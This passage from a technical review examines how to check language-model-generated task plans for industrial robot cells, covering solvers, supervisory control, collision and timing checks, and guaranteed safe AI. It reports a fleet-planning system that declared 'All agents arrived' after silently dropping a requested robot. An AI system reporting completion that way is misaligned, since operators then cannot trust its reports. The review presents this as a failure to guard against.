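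Refusing to execute plans that fail a check is only as reliable as the check itself. When GPT-4 checked plans in the same experiment, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. The GPT-5 results of Ramani and colleagues show that more recent models judge such plans far better, but these models still cannot be relied on to catch every invalid plan.

The factory also needs a fallback after a refusal. It can ask an engineer, continue with an earlier product, or use a slow plan in which only one robot works at a time. For the pin and the gear, robot A would finish all its tasks before robot B started. This plan has a single trace and satisfies both rules. A program can generate it from the task list without a language model, but the checker should still test it, because running robot B first would break the ordering rule. All these options are easiest before work begins, since waiting can ruin a part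 once there is adhesive on a panel.

### Letting a solver build the schedule

Instead of repairing a faulty order, a system can have a conventional program construct the order in the first place. The language model then supplies only a description of the problem. Su and colleagues use this approach for production lines. Their model lists the operations, assigns each to a robot and gives the order of operations on each workpiece. A program turns this into a disjunctive graph, which has two kinds of connection:

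- **Arrows** join operations whose order is fixed.
- **Undirected lines** join operations that need the same robot or machine, so that one has to wait for the other.

To solve the graph, the solver gives every line a direction without creating a cycle of operations that wait for each other. In the pin-and-gear plan, arrows join each robot's three tasks, and a line joins "Place pin" and "Place gear" because both need the board. Either direction satisfies the placing rule, so the solver cannot produce a schedule in which both robots place at once.

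The arrows in Su and colleagues' graph join only operations on the same workpiece, and the pin and the gear are separate workpieces. To enforce the ordering rule, an engineer would have to add an arrow from "Move pin" to "Move gear". Otherwise, the solver could return a schedule that breaks the rule.

The solver uses a simple rule. When two operations compete for a machine, the one that comes first in the language model's list goes first. With GPT-4o, the success rate on complex tasks was 68 per cent with the solver and zero when the model wrote the execution order itself. On simpler tasks with up to three robots, the rate was 87 per cent with the solver and 47 per cent without it.

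Most of the decline on complex tasks came from mistakes in the description. GPT-4o sometimes divided a job wrongly or assigned an operation to a robot that could not reach the part. A solver takes these assignments as fixed and schedules around them.

Peng and colleagues, who studied the aircraft-panel line, used language models for more of the work. One model translates the production constraints into equations, another turns the equations into code, and the optimisation program Gurobi finds the fastest schedule. On average, the equations were correct in 82 per cent of tests and the code in 90 per cent. But the equations for the minimum wait between steps, such as cooling before grinding, were correct only half the time. The equations for the maximum wait, such as the limit between gluing and riveting needed for the glue to hold, were correct 60 per cent of the time, and the code for them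 70 per cent. If these errors are independent, both steps succeed for a maximum wait only about 42 per cent of the time.

The models were small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Current models would probably do better, but this type of failure is still relevant. If the equation for the maximum wait is wrong, Gurobi can return a schedule that is optimal for those equations but lets the adhesive expire.

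### Supervisory control

Supervisory control is another way to construct safe behaviour. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) describes a supervisor as a controller that observes events and disables some of them to keep the system within its specification. The supervisor can disable only controllable events. In a robot cell, the start of a task is normally controllable, but its completion is not, because it depends on how long the robot takes.

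A program constructs the supervisor by working backwards from the states it must avoid:

1. Combine the model of the cell with the rules, and mark every state that breaks a rule.
2. Mark every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a marked state.
3. Mark every state from which the robots can no longer finish without passing through a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark, then disable every controllable event that leads to a marked state.

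For the pin and the gear, the supervisor prevents robot B from setting off until robot A has moved the pin, and prevents either robot from starting to place while the other is placing. It can block these actions directly because both are task starts. The supervisor reduces the original 49 states to 32 and permits exactly the 130 safe traces, while the plan repaired with two fixed links permits 115. With the supervisor, whichever robot is ready first can use the board.

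The second step matters when an event cannot be stopped. Suppose robot B's controller places the gear right after moving it, without waiting for a command. The supervisor then cannot block the placement, so it has to block the move before it starts.

The third step prevents deadlocks. In the example with two rails and two fixtures, the program marks the state in which each robot has clamped one end, because neither can finish from there. The supervisor therefore lets whichever robot clamps first complete its rail before the other starts. A repair loop would find this problem only if its checker tested for deadlock, and the model would still have to generate a fix.

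The method needs a complete model of the cell's events, and its state space grows as quickly as a model checker's. Compositional techniques like those of Mohajerani and colleagues help manage this growth too. The cell controller also has to apply the supervisor's decisions while the robots work, rather than follow a finished task list.

Language models can help write the input. Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, had one model translate an English description into a formal control problem and another look for mismatches, while conventional software built the controller. This was more robust than having a language model plan directly. *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) uses a model to repair errors in the formal input. This repair step corrects the description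 of the problem instead of the plan.

### Choosing between repair and construction

Construction works best when the operations are standard and the hard part is sharing robots and machines. It can also show that no plan exists. If the rules contradict each other, a complete solver reports this, and in supervisory control the starting state becomes marked. A repair loop in the same situation uses up its five attempts, and the engineer cannot tell whether the model failed or the task was impossible. Lim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the cell can make the requested product.

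For the two types of rule in the case study, most repairs may not need a language model. Fixing a failed ordering rule requires a link between two known tasks, and fixing a failed mutual exclusion rule requires a link in either direction. A short program could add these links and check that none of them creates a cycle. It would need help only if a required task were missing or the new links conflicted with existing ones.

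Lim and colleagues accept that fixed repair rules work in common cases. They use a language model because the right revision can depend on circumstances missing from the predefined models, such as which resources are available. The best change might be to give the gear to another robot or assemble it at a different station, and a program that can only add links could propose neither. Repair also lets the engineer start with a few important rules instead of a full description of the cell.

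The GAVEL experiments compare repair methods most directly, although they involve one simulated household robot and do not test whether it could physically reach and handle each object. On 100 long tasks, a small model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time without repair. Returning errors to the model raised this to 76.4 per cent, with an average of 2.7 model calls per task. Using a program to make the obvious corrections instead, such as opening a cupboard before reaching into it, raised it to 76.2 per cent with only one call per task. When the program made those corrections and the model handled the remaining errors, the success rate was 91.8 per cent.

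Wang and colleagues also tested a planner that built every plan from the difference between the current scene and the goal. It completed 60.2 per cent of 500 instructions but failed on all those that needed an appliance, because it could not infer, for example, that "wash the plate" meant running the dishwasher. Stronger language models still needed the program's checks and corrections. On a sample of 100 of the instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 38.6 per cent of the time without them and 99.4 per cent with them.

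For a robot cell, this suggests letting the language model choose which tasks the product needs and letting a solver work out which robot waits for which. The finished plan still needs a check, because the solver uses only the problem description it was given. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that when a translation misses a safety condition, a planner can satisfy the formal constraints and still violate what the user wanted. If the checker uses the same faulty description as the solver, it will pass the plan. If it uses rules that an expert has approved separately, it could catch the mistake.

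## Checking robot paths and timing

A plan can pass every check on task order and still make two robot arms collide. The plan model records that "Move gear" starts and finishes, but not how long the move takes or the arm's shape, path or speed. A motion planner, a program that computes a path for the robot's joints, has to supply these details later, and sometimes no suitable path exists.

*Navigating the Clutter* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often plans fail at this step. The researchers simulated up to nine robot arms moving objects across a grid with obstacles, in 480 test layouts that a search program had shown to be solvable. When GPT-5 wrote the task plans without any information about motion, 4 per cent succeeded with a standard motion planner and 14 per cent with one trained to steer around obstacles. Some plans assigned two arms to overlapping regions or gave an arm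 a target it could not reach, which no motion planner can correct. A much smaller language model, trained on feedback about which motions were possible, reached 62 per cent with the trained planner but 11 per cent with the standard one. The researchers designed the layouts to be cluttered, so plans would probably fail less often in a typical robot cell.

### Keeping two arms apart

Once each robot has a path and a timetable, a program can check the distance between the robots. Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, write the condition for two mobile robots as

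‖ξ_A(t) − ξ_B(t)‖ ≥ d_min  for every t from 0 to T

Here ξ_A(t) is robot A's position at time t, T is the end of the motion and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. One position is enough to describe a car or a drone, but an arm's elbow can be a metre from its gripper. For arms, the program has to measure the distance between their closest points:

min ‖a − b‖ ≥ d_min  for every t, over all points a in V_A(t) and b in V_B(t)

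V_A(t) is all the space that robot A occupies at time t, including any part it is carrying.

The condition "for every t" is hard to check because a motion has infinitely many instants. *MR-SPITE* (2026), which describes a faster way to find conflicts between robots, notes that programs commonly check a sample of them. Suppose a program checks ten instants per second while robot A's gripper passes robot B at 2 metres per second, so that the gripper travels 20 centimetres between samples. If the gripper's finger is 4 centimetres wide and the gear in its way is 6 centimetres wide, they overlap for only 10 centimetres of travel. The program then has an even chance of missing the contact, because the finger can be on one side of the gear in one sample and on the other side in the next. Son, Jung and Kim (2025), in *NeuralSVCD for Efficient Swept Volume Collision Detection*, call this a tunnelling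 error.

A safety margin can make sampling reliable. Let v be the highest speed of any point on either arm and Δt the time between samples. Every instant is within Δt/2 of a sample, and in that time each arm can move at most vΔt/2, so the gap between them can shrink by at most vΔt. If every sampled distance is at least d_min + vΔt, the arms stay at least d_min apart throughout. With ten samples per second at 2 metres per second, the margin is 20 centimetres, which is too much for two arms working over one board. A thousand samples per second reduce it to 2 millimetres but require a hundred times as many distance calculations.

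### Swept volumes

Another method considers the whole motion at once. A robot's swept volume is all the space it occupies at any time during a motion:

SV = ⋃ V(t)  for t from 0 to T

The robot will not hit a stationary object that lies entirely outside this volume. In the earlier shared-zone example, the volume swept by robot A's reach includes the arc of its elbow, so this check would find the contact with the waiting gear that the zone rule missed.

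Checking a robot's path only at sampled positions can miss many collisions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, used a standard motion planner to find paths for a single arm in six tight scenes, such as a cage and a narrow bookshelf, with 100 trials per scene and no sensor noise. Every path the planner returned had passed its checks at sampled positions. When the researchers checked the continuous motion against the full shapes of the obstacles, the arm collided in 53 to 93 per cent of the trials, depending on the scene. Correcting the paths with a swept-volume model reduced this to between 5 and 65 per cent. The scenes come from a benchmark with many narrow passages, so the rates in an open cell could be very different.

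The exact swept volume of a jointed arm takes a lot of computation to find, as *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) explains, so programs use approximations. A program may reject safe motions if its approximation encloses the true volume, but it can miss collisions only if the approximation leaves out part of that volume. Simple enclosing shapes also save time, because a program can skip the detailed comparison of two motions when the shapes around them do not overlap.

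Chen and colleagues approximate the volume with a neural network, which can make it too large or too small. The average error was about 3 to 4 millimetres for three types of arm. The network also outputs an uncertainty estimate, which the motion planner can convert into a margin. Among 150 spherical obstacles, again without sensor noise, a margin of two standard deviations reduced collisions from 8 per cent to none. The share of successful plans fell from 89 to 83 per cent, because the planner could no longer use some tighter gaps.

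Comparing the volumes that two moving arms sweep through does not require timing information, because if the volumes do not overlap, the arms cannot touch at any speed or after any delay, provided they stay on their paths. In *CoEnv* (2026), a coding agent writes programs for up to three real arms, and a separate checking program computes every arm's swept volume before each motion. If two volumes overlap, the checking program discards the action and the system plans again. No two arms collided in 100 trajectories on real hardware.

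If the swept volumes overlap, the arms may still be safe because they can pass through the shared space at different times. The pin and the gear go to the same board, so the volumes for the two placing tasks will probably overlap whatever paths the arms take, which would leave only timing or task order to prevent a collision.

### Returning conflicts to the language model

In the repair loop of Lim and colleagues, a counterexample is a bad order of events. A geometric check can also give the language model the time and place at which two robots will meet. In a system built by Khatana and colleagues, a language model chooses a sequence of points on a map, and a conventional planner turns it into a path. If the checker predicts a conflict, it reports the other robot, the time, the place and the smallest predicted distance. The language model then replans one robot's route while the other keeps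 its own, and the process repeats until the checker finds no conflict.

The researchers tested the method with two vehicles in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each vehicle had to visit 2, 5 or 9 target points and return to its start, and a trial failed if the vehicles came within 7 metres of each other. The researchers compared using a separate language model for each vehicle with using one model to plan both routes. The single model was faster when there were few targets, but its advantage shrank as the number grew. When the map was given as a list of which points connect to which, the model consistently produced valid routes, but with raw coordinates it sometimes chose points off the map.

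The study measured planning time and path length, but not how often the feedback turned a failing plan into a safe one. It also did not compare the feedback with simply asking for a new plan. The researchers also simulated two small drones flying together but flew only one in reality, so they did not test coordination on physical robots.

For the pin and the gear, similar feedback might be that the arms come within 3 centimetres of each other above the board at second 14. The language model could respond by adding a predecessor link, choosing a different waiting point or starting robot B later. Starting robot B later is the weakest repair because it works only if both robots keep to the timetable.

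### When one robot is late

Suppose the timetable has robot A place the pin from second 10 to second 13, and robot B place the gear from second 14 to second 17. The two tasks do not overlap, so the timetable satisfies the placing rule. If robot A then runs two seconds late, it places the pin from second 12 to second 15. Robot B still starts at second 14, and both arms work on the board for one second.

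| Situation | Robot A places | Robot B places | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 10 to 13 | 14 to 17 | none |
| A two seconds late, B follows the clock | 12 to 15 | 14 to 17 | 14 to 15 |
| A two seconds late, B waits for a signal | 12 to 15 | 15 to 18 | none |

The timetable can absorb a delay of up to one second. An engineer could raise this limit to three seconds, but every cycle would then be two seconds longer, and a four-second delay would still cause an overlap.

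In the last row, robot B waits for a signal that robot A has finished. This works for a delay of any length. When robot A is on time, the signal adds no delay, because robot B was not due to start until second 14. But if a protective stop halts robot A for ten minutes, robot B may stand idle for ten minutes too. On the aircraft-panel line, the adhesive could expire during such a wait, so a plan with this kind of time limit needs a clock as well as a signal.

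The signal does the same job as a predecessor link from "Place pin" to "Place gear". The untimed search assumes that the robots wait for such links. If a controller converts the plan into fixed start times, the robots no longer wait, and the search result no longer applies to what they do.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APEX-MR*, used order signals to run two industrial arms that build LEGO structures. Their program works in three steps:

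1. It makes a plan in which only one arm moves at a time, and divides each path into closely spaced poses.
2. It compares each pose with the other arm's earlier poses. If two of them would collide, the later arm has to wait until the earlier one has moved on to its next pose.
3. It removes waits that other waits already guarantee, and lets the arms move in parallel wherever no wait remains.

Each step waits only for earlier steps in a plan that already works, so the waits cannot form a circle and the arms cannot deadlock. During execution, the controller ignores the planned times and follows only the waits. In simulation, this was on average 48 per cent faster than moving one arm at a time, and 36 per cent faster than a method in which both arms start each task together and the quicker one waits for the other. However, the comparison in the second step uses individual poses, which must be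 close enough together to avoid tunnelling errors, where a collision between two poses is missed.

### Running the program on a virtual controller

A robot runs a program written in its manufacturer's programming language, and that program can contain mistakes that were not in the task plan or the computed path. A virtual controller is software that runs the same program on a simulated robot and reproduces much of the real controller's behaviour, including its joint limits and error messages.

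In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs in RAPID, ABB's robot programming language. The model could consult ABB's reference manual and 106 working examples from a vehicle manufacturer. All 21 programs it wrote were complete and correctly structured. The researchers reviewed the content of ten before simulation and marked four for correction because of problems such as missing tools or excessive speed. They then ran programs for a pick-and-place cell in RobotStudio, ABB's simulator, and returned any failures to the language model.

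In one task, a suction tool placed boxes on a pallet. The program released each box at a height suited to boxes 100 millimetres tall. When the boxes were 200 millimetres tall, this height was 60 millimetres below the top of the box, and the tool failed to release it. The program passed the structural check because its syntax was valid and the robot could reach every target. It would also have passed a task-level check, because tall and short boxes require the same tasks in the same order.

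Another task was to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid. With the short boxes, the program worked on the first attempt. With the tall boxes on a different pallet, the first two attempts failed because some targets were out of reach. The third attempt placed six boxes before a wrist joint went out of range, so a test that stopped after one box would have missed the fault. The language model changed how the arm returned to its home position, and the next version placed all 14 boxes.

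Zhou and colleagues used one simulated cell that people had set up in advance, and they did not test several robots working together or a safety controller. Their examples still show why a plan should go through this stage before it reaches a real cell, but the examples do not provide a failure rate because the researchers chose the tasks to illustrate particular problems.

### What a clean simulation covers

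A simulation is only as accurate as its model of the cell. *CoEnv* reconstructs a digital twin of the real workspace from camera images. A coding agent can test and rewrite its program in the twin up to ten times before the real arms move. The arms completed the task in 35 of 50 trials on real hardware. One recurring cause of failure was that objects in the twin were a few millimetres away from their real positions. When two arms had to lift a ball together, an error of 2 to 3 millimetres per arm was enough to prevent a stable grip.

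In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) report that feedback from a simulated copy of the scene, together with a language model that judged the outcome, raised the success of plans by GPT-5 and two smaller versions by about 39 per cent on average. This is good evidence that simulation finds faults, despite the old robotics saying they recall, that simulations are "doomed to succeed". It does not show that no faults remain.

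Even a perfect twin covers only the runs that someone simulates. If the simulator gives every task a fixed duration, robot A is never late and the overlap at second 14 never appears, however often the simulation runs. If the simulator includes realistic delays and robot A is two seconds late in one cycle out of 50, there is still a 67 per cent chance that 20 simulated cycles will contain no such delay. More runs would make the delay more likely to appear, but an engineer who sees only clean runs cannot tell whether the fault is absent or rare.

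### Searching a timed model

Timed model checking adds durations to an exhaustive search, and each duration can be a range instead of a single value. If robot A can finish placing the pin at any time from second 13 to second 14, the timetable passes. If it can finish as late as second 15, the checker returns a counterexample in which the arms overlap.

Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, compared this kind of search with simulation. They studied five mobile robots crossing a floor on intersecting paths. The robots' software used ROS 2, a common framework in which separate programs exchange messages. The researchers also described the system in Timed Rebeca, a modelling language for programs that exchange messages and take time to act.

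The model divides the floor into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each 25.5 centimetres wide. A robot jumps from one cell to a neighbouring one, and the model schedules its arrival according to its speed. At 0.5 metres per second, for example, crossing a cell takes 0.51 seconds. The checker can therefore skip the time between arrivals instead of creating a new state for every small step. It searches the possible orders of moves and messages and reports a collision if two robots' outlines, including a small margin, overlap.

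These jumps could cause tunnelling errors, so the researchers limited their length. The longest jump, diagonally across a cell, is about 36 centimetres, which is shorter than the 40-centimetre robots. They also limited the speed so that a robot takes more than two laser-scan periods to cross a cell. The limit is 1.275 metres per second with a scan every 100 milliseconds, and 0.91 metres per second with a scan every 140 milliseconds.

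The researchers checked six configurations and ran five simulations of each.

| Robot speeds (metres per second) | Time between scans | Result of the check | States explored | Simulations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8, mixed | 100 ms | safe | 19,264 | 0 of 5 |
| four at 0.3, one at 0.7 | 100 ms | safe | 20,554 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.9, mixed | 100 ms | safe | 15,747 | 0 of 5 |
| all at 0.9 | 140 ms | collision | 3,074 | 3 of 5 |
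| all at 0.5, with equal waiting times | 100 ms | collision | 6,816 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.6 to 1.0, mixed | 140 ms | collision | 1,740 | 5 of 5 |

The checker explored fewer states in the unsafe configurations because it stopped at the first collision. The fifth row is the most useful comparison. Every robot was well below the speed limit, but they all moved at the same speed and waited for the same time, so they tended to reach the crossings together. The checker found the collision in a single search, while three of the five simulations showed no collision. If the true chance of failure is 40 per cent per run, an engineer who ran only two simulations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

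The checker's agreement with the simulations is encouraging, but the two are not fully independent. The researchers had adjusted the model until it behaved like the ROS 2 code, and made the grid finer when a simulation showed a collision that the checker had missed. They did not use physical robots. Each "safe" result applies to one set of routes, speeds and waiting times, whereas the untimed search of a task plan covers every speed. The arrival check requires only that all the robots arrive in at least one possible execution, so passing it does not guarantee that they always will.

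The number of states again limits what can be checked. With ten robots, the checker explored 434,615 states, and longer paths or more robots exhausted the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Trinh and colleagues chose mobile robots partly because movement on a flat floor is easier to model than arm movement in three dimensions. A similar model of two arms over an assembly board would need a more complicated description of their positions.

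### Interruptions as probabilities

A timed model can show whether a delay could cause a collision, but a production planner also needs to know how often delays happen and how they affect production. Probabilistic models address this by assigning a probability to each event. *Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production* (Wete, Greenyer and colleagues, 2024) uses PRISM, a model checker for systems with random events, to model four robots that make twelve spot welds on the underside of a car. In the model, a robot can break down when it receives a new task. It then has to return to its home position for repair, and another robot may take over its weld.

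The researchers used statistical model checking, which samples random runs instead of searching every state. They tested whether the cell completes its cycle with a probability of at least 98 per cent, and the test passed after 113 runs, in about four seconds. A model with ten robots and 40 tasks also needed 113 runs. Sampling therefore avoids the growth in states, but the result is less certain, because a cell that failed in 2 per cent of cycles would still have about a one in ten chance of completing 113 in a row.

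They also simulated 2,000 production cycles with and without breakdowns. With their best scheduling method and no breakdowns, a cycle took 18.8 seconds on average and 25.9 seconds at most. With a 1.25 per cent chance of an interruption, the average rose to 28.3 seconds and the maximum to 92.5 seconds. A timetable based on the cycle without breakdowns would often have been wrong.

A 98 per cent threshold may be acceptable for finishing a cycle, but not for avoiding collisions. Wete and colleagues handled collisions separately by simulating every pair of movements by two different robots, running both movements at the same time, and forbidding the pairs that collided. If both movements always start together, this test can miss a collision that happens only when one robot starts late. Checking whether the movements' swept volumes overlap would find it, but would also forbid some pairs that are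 safe with the right timing.

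## What a passed check proves, premise by premise

Suppose a plan for the pin and the gear has passed, meaning the checker found no trace that breaks a rule. The engineer needs five premises to conclude that the two arms will not hit each other over the board.

| Premise | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The rules cover the relevant hazards |
| Translation | The formulas express the rules |
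| Model | The plan model includes everything the cell can do |
| Checker | The checking method is sound and the program implements it correctly |
| Execution | The robots carry out the checked plan from the starting state that the check assumed |

If the model and execution premises hold, whatever happens in the cell matches some trace of the plan model. If the checker premise also holds, a pass means that every such trace satisfies the formulas. Under the translation premise, a trace that satisfies the formulas also follows the written rules, and under the coverage premise, following those rules prevents the harm. If any premise is false, the cell may still be safe, but the pass is no longer a reason to think so.

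Usually only the premise about the checker has anything like a proof to support it. By itself, that premise supports only the much narrower conclusion that every trace of the plan model satisfies the formulas, which doesn't depend on the physical cell.

The chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are related. Suppose, for illustration, that the checker has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about a given plan and the other four premises each have a 5 per cent chance of being false. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 21 per cent, and a perfect checker would lower that limit only to 20 per cent. An engineer who doubts the other premises gains little by improving the checker.

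A failed check needs less supporting evidence than a passed one. The checker returns one counterexample, which an engineer can compare with the real cell. If the model of the cell was wrong, the result is an unnecessary repair to the plan.

Earlier examples showed that a passed check can be worthless when the rules omit a hazard or are mistranslated. The other three premises can fail even when every rule is correct.

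### A dropped part reported as placed

Robot A's gripper slips on the way to the board, and the pin falls to the floor. The arm continues to its target, opens the empty gripper and reports that it has placed the pin. This can happen whenever the controller marks an action as finished because the arm has reached its commanded position.

The controller's record of this run is one of the safe traces. It also satisfies the completion rule, because in the plan model the pin is on the board as soon as "Place pin" finishes. The model has no state in which the task has finished and the pin is somewhere else, so the search did not cover what actually happened. Lim and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the system can observe every event relevant to a safety rule.

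An engineer could let each placing task end in either success or failure. The original completion rule would then fail for any plan, because the model would always contain a trace in which a part falls. A workable rule is

F ((pin on board ∧ gear on board) ∨ stopped for help)

To satisfy it, the plan needs a branch for failed placements, and that branch works only if something in the cell notices the failure.

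Cameras may not be reliable enough to confirm that a robot's action succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites FailBench, a test of programs that judge from images whether a robot's manipulation succeeded. The best of 13 detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of the shares of successes and failures it identified correctly. If both shares were 77 per cent and 20 of 1,000 placements failed, the detector would miss about five failures and raise about 225 false alarms. A switch in the fixture would probably do better, though it can only detect that something is pressing on it.

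Samani and Atkeson point out that a filter for unsafe robot actions blocks only the violations its model can predict, so the model has to cover what the system can do.

### A person in the cell

The plan model also has no people in it. An engineer can add a person as a true-or-false condition that can change at any moment, which doubles the original plan's 49 states to 98. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests handling human behaviour this way. The model lists what a person might do without estimating how likely each action is, and the verifier has to check every action.

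The obvious rule is G (person inside → ¬ robot moving). Every plan that moves a robot breaks it, whatever the order of its tasks, because the person can walk in during the movement. The engineer learns from this failure that the protection has to come from something that reacts during execution.

If the engineer adds a gate that stops both robots when it opens, the rule can pass. But the untimed model treats the stop as instantaneous. A real arm takes time to stop, so the model leaves out executions in which someone reaches the arm while it is still moving.

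### How far to trust the checker

Checkers can have faults too, like the end-of-trace test published by Lim and colleagues, which would pass a plan that never places the gear.

A second checker, written by other people from the same definitions, would expose a fault in the first if the two disagreed. Agreement is weaker evidence because both teams may have misread the same definition. Using two language models to write the checkers would not remove this problem. Samani and Atkeson warn that language models can make similar errors when they share training data or context.

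Another option is to have the checker supply a proof with each pass. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough for a proof checker. For a task plan, the proof can simply be the list of pairs of plan and rule states that the search visited. A small program then confirms that:

1. the starting pair is on the list;
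2. every event that can follow a listed pair leads to another listed pair;
3. no listed pair violates the rule;
4. wherever the plan has finished, the rule allows the trace to end.

If all four conditions hold, no trace can break the rule, because each trace begins on the list and never leaves it. For the fully repaired pin-and-gear plan, the list has 29 pairs for each of the two original rules. If the search had skipped an event by mistake, the second condition would probably fail. The fourth would fail for the plan that never places the gear. The small program should work out the possible events directly from the task list, because otherwise it would repeat any mistake in the search program's plan model.

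A machine-verified checker gives stronger assurance because its developers use a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that the checker never passes a bad plan model. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Dalrymple paper, cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full formal proof, as a much larger precedent in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Such work has taken a great deal of skilled labour. Ammann expected AI to reduce this labour, noting that success on one benchmark of formal proofs had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. Models have improved greatly since then.

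Even a verified program depends on the computer that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### Restarting in the middle of a task

Every trace in Lim and colleagues' plan model begins with no task executed, but a power failure or a protective stop can leave the cell in a very different state.

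Suppose robot A develops a fault just after delivering the pin, while robot B is on its way with the gear. An operator sends robot A home and restarts its program from the first task. Robot A is now back at zero of its six events, and robot B has completed three. This is one of the 20 combinations, out of 49, that the search of the fully repaired plan could never reach. Robot A can fetch a second pin and carry it towards the board while robot B is still moving the gear, which the ordering rule was supposed to prevent.

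A restart needs no new check if the cell resumes in a pair the search visited, because the search also covered everything that can follow that pair. But the controller needs an accurate record of the cell's current state, including what each gripper holds and whether anyone has taken the pin off the board by hand. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI models running on robots, notes a similar weakness in control barrier functions, which keep a robot within safe limits as it moves. Their guarantees are only as reliable as the estimate of the robot's state and the assumptions in the model.

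If the cell resumes in any other state, the checker has to start a new search from there. The engineer also has to decide what the rules now mean, because the first pin has arrived but the second has not, and the original ordering rule mentions only one. Lim and colleagues leave checking during execution, when unexpected events occur, to future work.

### A plan edited after approval

An operator who wants a shorter cycle might delete the link that makes "Place gear" wait for "Place pin". The approved plan had 115 traces, all safe. The edited plan has 262, and in 132 of these both arms place parts at once.

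Adding a link is less dangerous because it can only remove traces, so a rule that held in every trace still holds in those that remain. But a badly chosen link can create a circular wait and stop the work.

A digital fingerprint can detect edits to the plan file. The checker computes a short code from the approved version, and the controller does not run a file whose code differs. The fingerprint should cover the rules, the model of the cell and the assumed starting state as well as the task list, because changing any of them can invalidate the pass. The fingerprint cannot detect changes that other software makes after the controller has accepted the file, such as when a controller replaces the links that set the order of tasks with fixed start times.

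### Changed plans in a simulated robot fleet

In a November 2026 experiment, Tuzov and colleagues at Innopolis traced what happens to commands after a language model turns them into plans. An operator types a request, and the model returns a structured plan. A coordination program then plans routes for the fleet, and a third layer of software drives each robot around a simulated map of about 67 by 38 metres. During this process, automatic rules called guards can change which robot does a task or where it goes.

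The researchers distinguish four properties that are easy to run together:

- **Structure:** the plan has valid fields.
- **Meaning:** the plan matches the operator's request.
- **Feasibility:** the robots can get through the space.
- **Reported completion:** an evaluator sees the robots in the expected positions.

The plan format alone does not make any of these follow from another.

Some of the guards' edits did no harm. Three saved plans sent an extra robot to a pickup, but in two other runs a guard had already removed the extra assignment. In another mission, two carrying tasks shared a drop-off point, so the plan could send both robots to the same spot. A guard moved their destinations 0.75 metres to either side, still inside the 1.5-metre zone around the point. The fleet completed eight of nine tasks in both recorded runs before this guard was added and all nine in the three runs afterward.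 The software and the model's hosting had also changed, so the guard may not have caused the improvement.

An operator asked for a column formation, and the first plan correctly put three robots behind a leader, 1.5 metres apart. When the operator repeated the request later in the session, the new plan put the robots side by side in a line 4.5 metres wide. This plan passed the structural check, and the robots assembled in the wrong shape. The route planner then found no path for the group. A rule that a column must have no sideways offsets would have caught the mistake before any robot moved.

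In another session, the route-planning component reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0, which the operator had included in the request, was still at its starting position. The system had dropped robot 0 when it replanned, and it checked only whether the remaining robots had arrived. The report was true of those robots, but the final chat record marked the mission as unsuccessful. A statement about "all" robots gets easier to satisfy as the set shrinks, and it is trivially true of an empty set. A specification should therefore take its list of robots from the original request and keep it fixed when the system replans. Tuzov and colleagues recommend reporting the requested, planned, skipped and arrived robots separately.

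Like the robot that dropped its pin, the evaluator does not check whether the robot is carrying anything. It marks a carrying task as complete after one position reading in the pickup zone and a later one in the drop-off zone, both from the same robot, so a robot that carried nothing would pass.

A separate test of plan writing used 44 commands, with five attempts at each. Five locally run models each passed between 70.0 and 87.3 per cent of their attempts when they could write freely. No robots ran in this test, and some of the checks were loose. One confirmed that a plan had the right number of steps and included a pause, but not that it contained the movements the command asked for.

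All 18 runs in the main simulation series completed their tasks, but this is not a success rate because the researchers had replaced two runs in one group of five. Those two had stalled at four of five tasks, and the successful replacements followed a software change. The series covers one map and two missions. The simulator gave the robots their exact positions, and the evaluation did not measure collision safety or the physical transfer of cargo. The formation and arrival failures each occurred once, so they show that such mismatches happen but not how often. The system did not search a plan model exhaustively.

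### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of argument from narrow systems to powerful AI in general. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out, so safety-critical AI should come with a quantitative guarantee. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
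- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a **verifier**, which proves that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

The paper ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. A correct exhaustive search of a plan model would reach about level 9 of 10 on the verifier scale, while hand-written rules for a few hazards are at level 3 of 7 on the specification scale.

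A task-plan check falls furthest short on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of including too much. A plan model describes what the plan permits but very little of how the cell behaves when a part slips or a person walks in.

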